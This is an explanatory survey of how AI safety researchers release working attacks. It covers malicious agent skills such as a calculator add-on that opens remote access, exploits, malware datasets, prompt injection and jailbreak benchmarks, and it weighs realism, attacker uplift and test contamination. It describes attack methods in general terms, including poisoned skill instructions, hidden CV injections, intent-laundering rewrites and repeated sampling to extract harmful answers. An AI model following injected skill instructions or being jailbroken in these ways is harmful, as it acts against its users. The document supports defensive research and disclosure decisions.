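# Publishing working exploits, malware and malicious instructions in AI safety datasets

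## What is a working malicious artifact, and in what forms can it be released?

AI safety researchers test models and their defences by attacking them. Many then publish the attacks as datasets so that others can repeat the tests or build better defences, and some of these attacks would do real damage outside the laboratory. One example is "math-calculator", a small add-on for AI coding agents. It is described as a tool for arithmetic, but one of its files also contains code that connects the user's computer to a remote server and gives whoever controls that server full interactive access to the machine. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found it while examining 98,380 add-ons from two public registries for *Do Not Mention This to the User*, and confirmed 157 of the add-ons as malicious.

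The add-on is an agent skill, a package of written instructions and helper scripts that an AI agent loads and follows with its user's privileges. An agent here is a language model that can run commands and open files as well as reply in text. Several widely used coding agents accept skills, and community registries list them without requiring a security review. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "consent gap" between what users approve and what skills do. A single approval lets a skill read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again.

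A working malicious artifact is a file or text that causes harm when someone runs it, installs it or gives it to a model without changing it. The calculator is an example, but a description of it is not, because a reader would still have to write the code. The distinction can blur, since a detailed enough description leaves an attacker little work to do. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking whether a disclosure only documents a weakness or substantially reduces the skill, labour or money that an attacker needs.

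### The kinds of artifact

A proof-of-vulnerability input triggers a flaw in a program, for example by crashing the program, but does nothing more. An exploit uses the flaw to gain something the attacker should not have, such as the power to run code on someone else's machine. Getting from the first to the second is hard enough that *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a benchmark for AI agents. In each of 898 tasks drawn from real flaws, the agent received a proof-of-vulnerability input and had to produce an exploit. Each target contained a freshly generated secret that only unauthorised code could reach. An exploit counted as working if the agent handed over the secret and a second AI agent confirmed that the attack had used the intended flaw and not an easier one. With standard defences switched off, the most successful model tested, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview,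 solved 157 tasks. Success rates fell substantially when the defences were on.

An exploit works against particular versions and configurations of a program, and the program's developers can usually patch the flaw it uses. Coordinated disclosure relies on this. The finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishes after a fix is released or a deadline passes. During the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it, the exploit still works on unpatched machines, and attackers can study the fix to locate the flaw.

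Malware files are programs that do harm when they run, and they often need no software flaw, only someone to open them. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) contains data on more than 3.2 million files, about half of them malicious. Only 2,991 are tagged with an exploited vulnerability, though the tags come from antivirus reports and surely miss cases. When there is no flaw to patch, defence depends on antivirus companies updating their products to recognise the file. Malware can therefore "work" in the sense that it runs or in the sense that it evades detection, and the evasion can be short-lived. *EMBER2024* sets apart 6,315 files that roughly 70 antivirus products all missed at first. When the products scanned these files again at least 30 days later, five or more flagged each one.

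A malicious agent skill attacks the agent and, through it, the user. The malicious content may be in the skill's scripts, where it resembles ordinary malware, or in its written instructions, which a code-only scanner will miss. It is unclear what a patch would fix, since an agent that follows an installed skill is working as designed. The agent's developers can narrow the permissions that skills receive, and a registry can delist the skill, but neither step changes the copies that people have already downloaded.

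Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system acts against its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. The injection works if the system follows the instruction. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which developers learned to close by keeping commands and data separate. A language model does not separate them, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything in front of it, including both the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV. David C thinks the problem may never be completely fixed, and advises developers to limit what a system can do while it reads text from untrusted sources.

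A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to make a model produce what it would normally refuse. Its success is measured as a rate. Maple and colleagues sent 264 plain harmful requests to eight open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and then sent the same requests reworded with known jailbreak techniques. They call the drop in the share of safe replies the "resilience gap". The share fell from 88.92% to 81.35%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it, which may reflect real robustness or errors in the automated grading. When a jailbreak spreads, a company that runs a model on its own computers can retrain it or add filters, but nobody can do that for copies of an open-weight model already on other people's machines.

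The 264 requests that Maple and colleagues started from are different, although safety datasets often store both kinds of text together. A plain harmful request asks outright for help with, say, a violent crime, and contains no technique for getting past a refusal. It works only if the model answers, which developers can train it not to do. It is hardly a malicious artifact under the definition above, since anyone who wants to ask the question can type it, but publishing it can damage the test that uses it.

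### The forms of release

The forms in the table run from most to least open, judged by what an anonymous member of the public receives.

| Form of release | What a researcher can do | What a researcher cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Full artifact | Run it, alter it and try any defence against it | Keep it from people who want to use it |
| Disarmed copy: altered so that it no longer works, with most of it kept | Study its structure and train detectors on it | Watch it act |
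| Sanitised text: sensitive or operative passages removed | Read it and test detectors that work on text | Repeat results that depend on the missing passages |
| Features or hashes only: measurements of a file, or a fingerprint that identifies it | Train on the measurements; confirm that two teams hold the same file | Inspect the file or devise new measurements |
| Gated access: people identify themselves, accept terms or wait for approval | After admission, nearly everything that full release allows | Start without permission or, usually, pass the data on |
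| Private test set with published scores | Compare the systems that the owner has tested | See the questions or repeat the test |
| No release | Read the findings | Check them against the data |

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, a 2026 study of live skill marketplaces, came with its labelled malicious skills, on the argument that marketplaces had already made them all public.

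The largest example of disarming comes from conventional malware. In *SOREL-20M*, Harang and Rudd (2020) published 9,919,251 malicious Windows files after changing two values in each file's header so that it would not run. They left the rest of each file intact, so other researchers could devise their own measurements of it. An earlier dataset, EMBER, had supplied only ready-made features, which Harang and Rudd say made such work difficult. They left out the harmless files over intellectual property concerns, so researchers could use the dataset to test how much malware a new measurement caught, but needed other data to test how often it raised a false alarm.

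A hash does not reveal a file's contents, but people can use it to find the file. Joyce and colleagues could not release their original files, so they published hashes and features, along with code that downloads the originals for anyone with the right access key to VirusTotal, the scanning service the data came from. In effect, VirusTotal controls who can download the files this way.

One dataset may use several forms of release at once. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,740 skills, including harmless ones. It releases the exact text of 9,735 and a sanitised text of the other five, which contained sensitive credentials. For some of the complete packages, which include scripts, it gives only hashes and directions for obtaining the original, because the source's licence or the dataset's own safety policy rules out republishing. A skill released without its scripts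 can still be harmful, because an agent needs only the text if the harm lies in the instructions.

Gated releases differ in what they require of applicants. Hugging Face, a site where many researchers post datasets, has a feature called *Gating Group Collections* that by default admits anyone who agrees to share contact details. Owners who want to vet applicants have to switch on manual review. Liu and colleagues, who found the calculator, set stricter terms. Their labels and analysis scripts are public, but anyone who wants the full malicious samples must state an institution and an intended use, and agree not to redistribute them. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) obtained those samples directly from their creators, so people could review the labels again, which would not have been possible with published scores alone.

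Private test sets are common for prompts. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12,000 public prompts per language for practice and another 12,000 private ones for the official test. Maple and colleagues built a more closed jailbreak benchmark on it. They withhold the attack prompts, templates and code, but let approved auditors see them under controlled conditions. They also withhold some scores, such as each model's result on each type of harm, until they can attach margins of error.

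A paper that chooses "no release" for a malicious artifact usually still publishes information about it. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how planted web posts can sway AI search engines, reports its measurements but withholds the templates that would help someone plant such posts. *Technical Report* (2026), a survey of skill marketplaces, documents many of the 76 malicious skills it confirmed and omits others, partly because some were still active.

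### Realism, uplift and contamination

The case for releasing real attacks rests on ecological validity, which is how well a test result carries over to real conditions. It differs from construct validity, which *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes as whether a procedure measures the intended property at all. Concern about ecological validity extends beyond attack data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how AI systems behave in the world. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) separates realism of content from realism of style, a distinction that also applies to malicious skills. A laboratory-made skill might contain harmful code but read like nothing a real attacker would write. A detector could then score well by learning the laboratory's style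 and still miss real malicious skills.

Most of this material is also dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. An exploit helps a defender judge how serious a flaw is, decide what to patch first and check that the patch works. It also lets an attacker exploit the flaw without the expertise to write the code. Publishing a dual-use dataset does not necessarily do harm, because attackers may already have the same material.

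The quantity that matters for harm is counterfactual uplift, or what a release adds to attackers' ability beyond what they could get without it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses a related term, "marginal risk", for the added risk of releasing an AI model openly compared with existing alternatives. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) turns the idea into a subtraction. A developer estimates the risk if an AI assistant stays unreleased, from the time it takes to cause the harm and the willingness of novices to spend that time, then estimates the risk with the assistant and its safeguards in place, and takes the difference. The same sum applies to a dataset:

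uplift = risk with the release − risk without it

People can disagree about the second term. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that evaluators usually compare a model with what an internet search turns up, but could instead compare it with other available models. It warns that a baseline of available models rises with each new one, so total risk could grow quickly while each step looks small. Attack datasets seem open to the same problem, since each one makes the next look less novel. The baseline can also fall. If a marketplace deletes a malicious skill after researchers report it, a dataset that includes the skill may become the easiest place to find it.

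Publishing a benchmark's prompts can lead to contamination, in which test material gets into a model's training data and inflates its score, even if no attacker is involved. Developers can train on public prompts deliberately or collect them by accident with the rest of the web, and in either case the model may do well on the test without being any safer. A benchmark might therefore keep even plain harmful requests private.

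Publishing a dataset of real attacks in full gives the most faithful test and lets outsiders check the work. It also gives readers any uplift the attacks provide and exposes the test to contamination. Withholding the attacks limits both problems, but other researchers can then check less of the result, and a defence developed on altered or invented attacks may fail against real ones. A team cannot publish in full and reconsider later, because copies spread. Maple and colleagues therefore treated each disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm that could realistically follow.

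## How much does a safety test lose when its attacks are synthetic or altered?

The ethics section of *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* gives two reasons for publishing real malicious skills: results in the field are hard to reproduce, and synthetic benchmarks understate how difficult detection is in live marketplaces. If the second reason is right, withholding or altering real attacks makes a test overstate how well defences work. However, the study did not test this claim directly, and its results give the claim little support.

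The team built a two-step detector. A small language model ranks the passages of a skill by how much of the model's attention they draw, and a larger model then judges whether the top five are malicious. In the laboratory, the team tested the detector on 141 skills, 21 of which contained attacks inserted with the Skill-Inject benchmark. It caught 11 of the 21 (52%) and raised no false alarms. The team then scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, and two of its members reviewed 359 that this detector or a comparison detector had flagged. They confirmed 131 as malicious and 27 as false alarms. Another 80 were security tools, which are designed for attacks but don't threaten their own user, and the reviewers could not settle the remaining 121. Excluding the tools and the disputed cases, precision (the share of flags that were right) was 83%, down from 100% in the laboratory.

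The rarity of malicious skills in the marketplaces could by itself explain the drop. About one laboratory skill in seven was malicious, against roughly one in a thousand confirmed in the marketplaces, so the detector had far more harmless skills to flag by mistake. Even if every disputed case was a false alarm, it wrongly flagged only about 0.1% of the marketplace skills. It flagged none of the 120 harmless laboratory skills, but a sample that small could produce no false alarms even if the error rate were many times higher than 0.1%. Recall, the share of malicious skills caught, rose to 83% (109 of 131). That figure is probably too high, because nobody reviewed the skills that both detectors passed. Neither the drop nor the rise in recall shows whether the real attacks were harder to detect.

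### Real and generated skills side by side

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* comes closer to a fair comparison. The team ran six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets. Two datasets contain real skills. One is MalWild, the team's name for the set of 157 that includes the calculator. The other is the real part of a collection that Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) assembled for *MalSkillBench*. The other five datasets contain attacks that researchers wrote or generated. Some detectors apply only fixed rules, and others use a language model, for which the team tried three models. The table gives recall for some of the combinations.

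| Detector | MalWild (real) | MalSkillBench (real) | MalSkillBench (synthetic) | Range over the other four synthetic sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's skill-scanner, rules only | 3.2% | 23.0% | 44.7% | 0.0–74.7% |
| NVIDIA's skillspector, rules only | 95.8% | 41.2% | 42.7% | 11.8–80.7% |
| skillscan-security, rules only | 98.9% | 92.5% | 75.2% | 53.8–96.7% |
| skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 91.6% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 85.0–98.0% |
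| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 88.7% | 88.0–97.3% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard with Qwen3.6 | 72.6% | 83.8% | 85.9% | 87.0–94.7% |
| AI-Infra-Guard with DeepSeek-V4 | 9.5% | 79.1% | 82.0% | 90.0–96.8% |

The team found that scores on real skills tended to be lower and more spread out, but results differed greatly between the two real datasets. In seven of the 12 combinations that used a language model, recall was lower on MalWild than on any of the five synthetic sets. But in nine of all 16 combinations, detectors caught a larger share of MalSkillBench's real skills than of its synthetic ones. The detector's configuration can matter more than whether the skills are real or synthetic. Cisco's scanner caught 3% of the MalWild skills with rules alone and 92% of them with Qwen3.6.

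Real material seems to contain more borderline cases. The 34 harmless skills in MalWild were all labeled "malicious" until the team reviewed them, so they look suspicious and tend to cause false alarms. Detectors were also less consistent on this dataset. When the team ran AI-Infra-Guard three times on identical input, its verdict changed for 64% of MalWild skills, compared with 11% to 24% in the synthetic sets. People who invent attacks for a benchmark usually mean each skill to be clearly malicious or clearly harmless, so their tests will have few of the cases that marketplace moderators find hardest.

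Guo and colleagues argue that testing on real skills alone is misleading, which is nearly the opposite of the marketplace study's claim. Their benchmark combines 703 real malicious skills with 3,214 generated ones, plus 27 from the test suites of existing tools. To generate a skill, they had a language model adapt examples from real malicious software packages or from collections of prompt injections, and hide the result in an ordinary marketplace skill. A coding agent then ran the skill in a sandbox, and the team kept it if the intended behaviour appeared. Much of the underlying code therefore derives from real malware, so the generated skills are only partly synthetic. The check is weaker for written instructions than for code, because a skill with injected instructions passed even if the agent noticed the attack and refused. Some of the generated attacks may therefore not work.

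The choice of test set changed the ranking of the tools. VirusTotal caught 21.6% of the malicious skills in the full benchmark but 87.9% of the real ones, which moved it from near the bottom to near the top. AI-Infra-Guard's rate fell from 86.6% to 74.0%. Of the 703 real skills, 609 deliver malware, and two accounts uploaded 81% of the collection. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that deliver malware but only 9.1% of the 33 that steal credentials.

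Both VirusTotal figures are correct, but they have different uses. A marketplace can use a figure like the 87.9% to estimate how much of the malware in circulation VirusTotal would have stopped, but that figure is close to useless for predicting whether VirusTotal will cope when attackers change their methods. The synthetic skills help test this because they cover 108 combinations of attack type, goal and placement, many of them rare or absent in the real collection. However, their proportions come from the benchmark's design, so the 21.6% does not predict what VirusTotal would catch in any actual marketplace.

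MalWild is also unbalanced, with Guo and colleagues reporting that 86 of its 157 skills came from a single upload of near-identical packages impersonating commercial brands. A detector that misjudges this template could lose much of its score, which may be why recall on MalWild varies so widely. The labels on real skills are also uncertain. *Demystifying Detectors* removed duplicates from the 703 real skills in MalSkillBench, leaving 193, and confirmed 148 of those as malicious. It confirmed only 95 of the 157 in MalWild. Researchers who generate attacks at least know what they meant to include, but the same paper could identify no attack in six synthetic skills labelled malicious.

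Collections of real attacks also become outdated. Registries often remove malicious skills soon after someone reports them, so Guo and colleagues had to recover deleted ones from the version histories of code repositories. Antivirus companies learn to detect older files, so a high score may partly reflect this prior knowledge. Newer kinds of attack are rare in them. Only 12 of the 703 real skills try to change the agent's goals, identity or rules, which is too few to tell a good detector of such attacks from a poor one.

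A detector trained on synthetic skills may learn the style of the laboratory that made them. Wang and colleagues tested a similar problem with *MaliciousSkillBench*, which pools skills from many sources. They trained simple text classifiers and scored them by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights performance on malicious and harmless skills equally. The best classifier scored 0.932 when they split the skills at random, but 0.665 when they tested it on three sources kept entirely out of training. It still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills from those sources, but it also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones.

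The three sources mix real and constructed attacks, so the experiment measures the effect of moving to a new source and cannot isolate the effect of moving from synthetic to real attacks. It does suggest that realistic harmless material is as important to a test as realistic attacks. Most of the false alarms, 293 out of 340, involved harmless skills from a single source. Balancing the training data lowered the false-alarm rate on unfamiliar sources to 43.3%, which is still too high to be usable. Adding more varied harmless skills gives attackers nothing, so it makes sense for a benchmark team to try that before concluding that only more live malware will improve the test.

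### What "realistic" covers

Several properties make an attack realistic, and a dataset can keep some while losing others. How much less useful the test becomes depends on which of the lost properties the tested system uses.

| Property | Tests that need it | Tests that can often do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Real wording | Tests of detectors that read instructions, or of when a model refuses | Tests of scanners that match patterns in code |
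| Real structure: the files, their layout and length | Tests of scanners that inspect whole packages | Tests of how a model answers one request |
| A live payload: code that does harm when run | Tests of antivirus products; tests that run the skill and watch it | Tests of detectors that read only the instructions |
| A live server address | Tests of reputation checks; tests in which the skill downloads further code | Tests of scanners that look at what the code does |
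| A real distribution of cases | Estimates of how many current attacks a defence stops | Tests of whether a defence can handle each kind of attack |

The choice of payload most affects the results of scanners that recognise known files. The totals in *MalSkillBench* allow a rough comparison within one category, skills that deliver malware. VirusTotal caught nearly all the real ones, but the overall figures imply that it caught fewer than one in ten of the roughly 220 generated ones. The most likely reason is that the real skills led to software that antivirus companies had already catalogued. VirusTotal would appear to miss almost all attacks of this kind in a test that replaced real payloads with newly written equivalents, and to catch almost all of them in a test that used only old payloads.

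Other scanners depend much less on bundled code. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of scanner on 67,453 skills from the ClawHub registry. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that the registry judged malicious, while SkillSpector, which in this registry examines instructions and declared capabilities, flagged 14. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the 25,504 skills that the registry judged merely suspicious. The registry's verdicts are not independent of the scanners, because the automated system that produces them takes the scanners' results as input. Still, the pattern suggests that removing bundled code would ruin a test of VirusTotal and do much less damage to a test of SkillSpector.

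Missing code can make detectors that use a language model more likely to miss malicious skills or flag harmless ones. In *Demystifying Detectors*, skill-vetter recognised malicious instructions in 92 cases but passed the skill because the package contained no code to carry them out. It also counted missing or inaccessible code against harmless skills. A dataset that publishes a skill's instructions without its scripts could therefore make skill-vetter seem less accurate on both malicious and harmless skills.

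The effect of replacing a live server address with a dummy one is less clear. Guo and colleagues found that the malicious code in the calculator skill does the same thing as code in an older malicious Python package, with only the address changed. A scanner that matches the structure of the code should give the same verdict on both, and on a version with a dummy address. A scanner that looks up the reputation of addresses could no longer use the address as evidence. A language model might or might not flag the altered code, because reserved addresses such as example.com often appear in tutorials, and the model could mistake the attack for a teaching example.

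Addresses also show which attacks belong together. The marketplace study linked 19 skills into five campaigns because skills from apparently unrelated authors led to the same live domains. Replacing every address with the same dummy would make the skills look like one large campaign. Giving each original address its own dummy would keep the real links between skills, but nobody could then check who controlled the servers.

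A test that runs a skill and watches what happens may need only an attempted connection. The sandbox check in *MalSkillBench* looked for network activity aimed at the expected address, so in principle it did not need a working criminal server at the other end. But if an attack downloads its harmful part later, a dead address leaves the test with nothing to observe after the first step. This also happens in unaltered collections of real attacks, because attackers' servers go offline.

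No study appears to have scored the same malicious skills with live addresses and then with dummy ones, changing nothing else. The experiment would take few resources, but it would need repeated runs, because AI-Infra-Guard gave different verdicts on identical input for so many MalWild skills that a difference in a single before-and-after comparison could be noise rather than an effect of the edit.

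When a team alters only a few records, the maximum loss can be calculated. Wang and colleagues sanitised five of their 7,505 malicious skills, which can change recall over the whole collection by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Koc and colleagues redacted 387 values that looked like passwords or keys, which affects at most 0.6% of their skills. But the redaction removes exactly what a scanner for exposed passwords and keys is supposed to find, and one of the three scanners in the dataset reports such findings. A published average could hide a large loss on that task.

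### Requests and jailbreaks

For prompts, whether answering would do harm matters more than whether a person or a model wrote the text. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) argue in *ClearHarm* that answering many of the requests in existing safety datasets would do no harm. Their example comes from StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden requests introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). It asks for a bot that automates hate speech on social media, with step-by-step instructions and an example in Python. Deleting the word "hate" leaves a request for an ordinary posting bot, and ChatGPT answered that request in detail.

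Some jailbreaks reword a request so heavily that they can remove the harmful part. The model then helps with something any developer would permit, and the test may record a successful attack. The user could still put that help to hateful use, but could have got it by asking the innocent question without a jailbreak. The attack therefore gives little counterfactual uplift, and the test has a construct validity problem. Replacing the request with one from a real criminal would not fix this if the real request were equally ambiguous.

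Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI therefore compiled 179 requests that they consider useful only for causing harm. The requests concern biological, chemical, nuclear and conventional weapons and malicious code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them, along with the list of categories from which the team chose. If the argument is right, synthetic prompts can make a better test than more natural ones, as long as their meaning is clear.

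StrongREJECT makes a different trade between safety and realism. It uses requests that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour, so the replies are easy to grade and researchers can publish them without spreading dangerous knowledge. The choice of easy requests also limits what the test can show, because a model that answers has not revealed anything hard to find. ClearHarm's questions are closer to the catastrophic misuse that developers worry about most, but a researcher who gets a good answer to one may be unable to publish it.

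Hollinsworth and colleagues report that many jailbreaks did much worse on ClearHarm than on StrongREJECT and two other datasets in their internal tests, but they give no numbers. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) describes a later test in which language models acted as attackers, using the first 50 ClearHarm requests. Every attacker model succeeded more often than it had on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The two results are consistent, since the earlier comparison did not include HarmBench, but the later one shows that an unambiguously harmful request can still be easy to get answered. The more capable attackers also did better on both datasets, by a similar margin. A study that measures only how attack success grows with the attacker's ability may therefore lose little by using either dataset, even though the success rates differ.

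Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, find that requests in safety datasets rely too much on words with obviously sinister associations, which real attackers would avoid. They adapted their method of removing such words into a jailbreak, which succeeded at least 90% of the time. They conclude that the usual datasets test whether a model refuses alarming words more than whether it recognises a harmful purpose.

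Golchin and Wetter's rewriting method resembles the deletion in the ClearHarm example, but they draw a different lesson from it. They say that their rewriting strictly preserves the malicious intent and every relevant detail, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues would say that a request without its alarming word may have become acceptable. Both could be right about different requests. Rewriting the ClearHarm questions in this way would help to separate the two explanations, because those questions should stay harmful however someone phrases them. Neither ClearHarm nor StrongREJECT started from records of what attackers type, so neither can show how far its wording departs from theirs.

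The grading method can also affect a test's results more than the realism of its prompts does. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three open-weight models with the same 50 requests. One attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model graded the replies by StrongREJECT's criteria, which include how specific and convincing the answer is. For one of the three models, the researchers read the 50 final replies and found that 31 merely restated the request. Counting those replies as harmful answers would be a mistake even if the prompts were authentic.

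Tests also often omit a real attacker's ability to keep trying. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% after 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent plain requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model, 100 times each without any jailbreak. By the StrongREJECT criteria, half of the requests eventually produced a harmful answer, whereas none did when sent only once. Researchers can add repeated attempts to a test without publishing any working attacks.

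## How much does publication add to what attackers can already do?

Researchers who publish real attacks often argue that doing so adds little to what attackers can already do. The study of live skill marketplaces argued that its malicious skills were already public. Harang and Rudd defended SOREL-20M partly on the grounds that its malware was old and antivirus products should recognise it. Each of these arguments is true of only some material.

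Some attackers have exploits before researchers publish anything. Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics* cites the security company VulnCheck's finding that 28.96% of the flaws known to have been used in real attacks in 2025 had evidence of attacks on or before the day they entered the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. But an exploit that one criminal group holds is not available to every other group, and its owners have good reasons not to share it.

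An exploit's age protects users only if they have installed the fix. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* examines how quickly nearly 500 organisations fixed flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Kenna, which sells software for managing such flaws, commissioned the Cyentia Institute to do the analysis. The organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products, but about 900 days for Linux and SAP products. A two-year-old exploit may therefore be nearly useless against Google and Microsoft products but still work against many Linux and SAP systems. Detection has a similar limit, since it protects only people who run an up-to-date security product, and an attacker may be able to alter a file until the product no longer recognises it.

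Collecting and checking attacks is also useful in itself, because much of what people post as exploit code is worthless. VulnCheck's researchers review public code for the company's exploit database. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that they accepted about 45% of the new GitHub repositories they reviewed in 2026, down from about 51% over the previous couple of years. ("PoC" stands for proof of concept, code that demonstrates a flaw.) They most often rejected a repository because it contained no exploit. Other rejected repositories held AI-generated code that did not work, or malware aimed at whoever downloaded it.

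Someone who tried repositories at random would need to try a little over two, on average, to find one that VulnCheck would accept. A vetted list therefore saves little work for one exploit, though the savings add up for anyone who wants hundreds. A research team can save its readers much more work if it runs every attack, records which version of the program each attack works on, and includes that version in the package. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in stressing how bad the unsorted repositories are, but its business of sorting exploits also suggests that the sorting is worth paying for.

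For a single exploit, the uplift to an attacker is roughly a saving:

saving = cost of the cheapest alternative − cost of using the release

How much a published exploit helps attackers depends on the time, skill and money they would otherwise need to find it elsewhere, buy it or write it. Publication may add almost nothing for a state agency with its own exploit writers, but it may give a novice an exploit they could not have obtained any other way.

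### Attacks before and after publication

If publication saves attackers a lot of work, attacks should increase after it. This is hard to test because nobody can observe the same flaw with and without publication. Researchers have to compare attacks on one flaw before and after it becomes public, or compare flaws that became public in different ways. Either comparison can mislead if attackers would have chosen the publicised flaws anyway.

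Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, studied software flaws that attackers had used before public disclosure. They took malicious files known to exploit particular flaws and searched for each file's first appearance in download records that the antivirus company Symantec held for 11 million Windows computers. They found 18 flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to such attacks. The attacks before disclosure lasted 312 days on average, and for 15 of the 18 flaws they reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

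This is some evidence against the argument that attackers already have the material. A few attackers had these exploits for most of a year, but most of the attacks came after others learned of the flaws. However, the 100,000-fold rise is the largest in the sample, and the study has no comparison group. People may disclose a flaw because attacks on it have become common enough to notice, so the attacks might have kept growing anyway. The study also starts from files that Symantec eventually learned to detect, so it misses early files that disappeared before then. Even if disclosure caused the whole rise, the study would not show how much of it came from published exploit code, because disclosure can also mean releasing a description of the flaw or a patch.

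*Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase With Vulnerability Disclosure* examines publication and patching separately. Attacks on secret flaws grew slowly until the flaws were published, then fell rapidly. When a developer patched a flaw that nobody had published, attacks spiked and then gradually declined. One explanation is that attackers learned from the patch where to look. If so, attackers can learn a good deal from a patch alone, and the effect of publishing an exploit should be compared with that rather than with secrecy.

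*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) makes a comparison closer to a researcher's actual choice, between flaws that finders announced to everyone at once (full disclosure) and flaws that finders first reported privately. It uses 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Full disclosure brought attacks forward and spread them to more of the firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same. In a summary for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra add that attacks on fully disclosed flaws ended sooner. They infer that defenders put countermeasures in place faster, and they decline to conclude that private reporting is better.

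That inference gives some support to the argument that publication helps defenders. A commentary in SC Media, for example, argues that hiding exploit code disarms defenders without stopping attackers. However, full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when people reported more flaws overall, perhaps because security staff were already overloaded. The comparison also does not fully separate cause from selection, because finders chose how to disclose each flaw. Those who went public at once may have found different kinds of flaws or dealt with less cooperative vendors.

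Exploit code is published even more selectively than flaws are disclosed. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) studied 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploits for 3,164. About 4.1% of flaws had public exploit code within a year. Where code appeared, the median delay was two days, but the mean was 91 because a minority of exploits came much later. Some types of flaw were much more likely than others to get an exploit, and severe flaws were slightly more likely. The study did not measure attacks, but these differences make a simple comparison of flaws with and without public code unreliable, because whatever attracts exploit writers to a flaw may also attract attackers.

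Kenna's report found that, of almost 60,000 flaws, 6.5% had public exploit code, 3.7% had recorded attacks and 1.3% had both. By these figures, attackers used about one in five of the flaws with public code, against about one in 40 of the rest. Public code is therefore a useful warning for someone deciding what to patch first, but an incomplete one, because about two-thirds of the flaws that attackers used had no known public code.

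Among flaws with recorded attacks, those with public code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. Attacks came 98 days earlier on average when the code came out before the patch than when it came out afterwards. Kenna Security goes too far in saying that the analysis ruled out every other explanation for this difference. The analysts tested whether early exploit code led organisations to fix flaws or detect attacks sooner, and found that it did neither. Organisations took 63 days on average to fix flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch and 53 days to fix the others.

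The analysts did not test whether exploit writers and attackers prefer the same flaws, and they could not rule out that some code became public because attacks were already under way. Restricting the comparison to flaws that let an attacker run code remotely removes one difference between the groups, and the gap then widened to nearly 30 times. This comparison still doesn't account for how widely people use the affected program. Detection could also inflate the gap, because defenders can write a detection rule more easily when they have an exploit to test it on, and attacks without a rule may go unrecorded. The 98 days depend on how long the analysts watched. An earlier volume gave 47 days, and according to the report, that gap keeps growing as the observation period lengthens.

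The evidence that publication makes attacks happen sooner is stronger than the evidence that it makes them more numerous. Mitra and Ransbotham and Kenna's analysts both found earlier attacks when information came out early, although only Kenna's comparison concerned exploit code. Mitra and Ransbotham found no change in total attacks, and the 15-fold gap in Kenna's data could be largely due to selection. If publication mainly makes attacks happen sooner, releasing a dataset of exploits should do much less harm once nearly everyone has patched the flaws than while the patches are new.

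Individual cases rarely show how much publication helped attackers. DeepStrike's *zero day exploit statistics 2025* describes Copy Fail, a flaw that developers patched in April 2026. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed it as exploited, days after a public exploit appeared. The public exploit may have enabled the attacks, or attackers may have worked from the patch without it.

### What a model can build from a patch

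All of these studies use data from before AI models could write exploits on their own, when attackers needed skill and time to turn a patch into an exploit. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the relevant patch, and that in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

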